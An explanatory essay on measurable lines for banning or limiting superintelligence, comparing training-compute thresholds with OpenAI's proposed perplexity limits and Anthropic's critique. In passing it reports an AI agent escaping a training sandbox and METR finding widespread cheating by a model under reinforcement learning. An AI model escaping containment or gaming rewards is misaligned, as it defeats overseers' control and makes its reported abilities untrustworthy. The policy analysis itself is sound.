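The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), defines ASI as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so the draft adds a substitute that inspectors can measure, the amount of computation used in training. It forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

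Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than Hawley and Blumenthal. On September 23, 2026, they proposed to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Six days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the new term US law's existing definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. A ban on super intelligence under that definition would be absurd, because it would cover even spam filters.

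Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that statutes, state laws and contracts still use "AI", so organisations have to manage two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems.

The leaders of six technology companies also signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Loose wording does little harm in a voluntary promise, but if a law with penalties were worded as loosely, a judge would have to decide whether it covered software as ordinary as a spam filter or only systems that could end humanity.

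### Seeing the line before crossing it

To prove that someone had broken a ban on systems that outperform all humans, officials would have to test a finished system. If the system were as dangerous as supporters of the ban believe, testing it could be a serious risk. A ban therefore needs a line that people can recognise before they cross it.

Nuclear agreements use fixed limits. The 2015 deal with Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually need. Inspectors could measure enrichment and identify a violation before Iran built a bomb.

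Computing limits are the nearest equivalent for AI. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and the run needs chips and electricity that inspectors can find. But operations are much more loosely linked to ability than enrichment is to bombs, and the link keeps changing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

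So the 10<sup>26</sup> line in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would miss most of that year's models from one of the leading companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, uses the same number to define a frontier model. Lawmakers presumably picked it to cover only the most powerful systems, but within about a year some of the most powerful systems were below it.

A lower limit has the opposite problem. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 20 times what the draft treaty would allow. The treaty's drafters accept this because they want a wide safety margin. But the margin would shrink as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result fell to a third each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years.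 The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

### Limits that can move

In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI post from November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits are meant to be early and measurable, but they could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

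They want the limits shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI paused in September after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

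The yardstick comes from an essay by Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has *N* tokens, then

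log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the model's "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before any later training.

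OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this sample, and models began to resolve open mathematics problems at around 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

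| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Models begin to resolve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

A big advantage of this measure is that developers can forecast it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could therefore see before a large training run that the result would probably cross a limit, which a definition of ASI doesn't allow. Unlike a limit on operations, perplexity also reflects better methods.

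Much less is known about what lies beyond the limit. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear at 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at this task than even quite small models of the time. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago, when it could hardly do anyone's job.

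### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but he argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He also argues that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for answers that score well.

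His best evidence is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that they have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The whole difference came after pretraining. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 appeared almost three years apart with little difference in loss, so a limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between.

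A company close to a limit could easily game the measure by making its model look worse at prediction. It could leave code like the test sample out of pretraining and supply it afterwards. It could also put its money into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". That worry is reasonable, because training that rewards high scores can also reward cheating, and METR found a lot of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

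Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its model's log-perplexity is 0.69, and that model seems to have reached the range that worries Pachocki.

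Dividing by the number of characters would fix this. But each company also tests on its own private code, and some code is more predictable. An outside body could keep a secret sample and test every company's models on it, though neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman also didn't say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

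Pachocki partly answers Kaplan by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests some candidates for the other measurements: how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. Kaplan's main concern is AI that improves itself without human oversight. The share of research done by AI measures that much more directly than skill at predicting code does, but it is harder to forecast before a training run. A good limit would probably need both kinds of measurement.

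Any shared limit would also have to come soon. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times the 2022 to 2025 rate of 0.022. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Mowshowitz reports, but doubts, a suspicion that the acceleration is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. If the new rate is real, negotiators may have only months to agree on the first limit.

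### Which line for which rule?

The right kind of line depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Disclosure rules can use a crude line, such as a computing threshold. If a harmless model crosses it and its developer has to publish a safety report, the only harm is some unnecessary paperwork, so lawmakers can set the threshold low and revise it often.

Capability thresholds are the best tool available for decisions about releasing a model. Hospitals, banks and power companies care much more about whether a model can hack them, or help someone else do it, than about its general intelligence. If a developer sets a threshold too high, it can sometimes correct the mistake by restricting access to the model or withdrawing it. It can't do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, so the threshold for publishing weights should be stricter than the one for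 offering a chatbot.

Agreements between rivals need a number that all of them can measure in the same way and that none can quietly change. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft instead made money depend on "AGI", a term the two companies could interpret differently. A shared limit on perplexity would work better, but only if someone outside the companies does the measuring.

The endpoint is most useful for asking whether people want superintelligence at all, which no test can settle. Altman and Brockman think society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. A rough definition is enough for citizens to vote on that. But to enforce a vote against superintelligence, a government would need a line short of it that inspectors can measure, and would have to accept that this line would also stop some harmless training runs.
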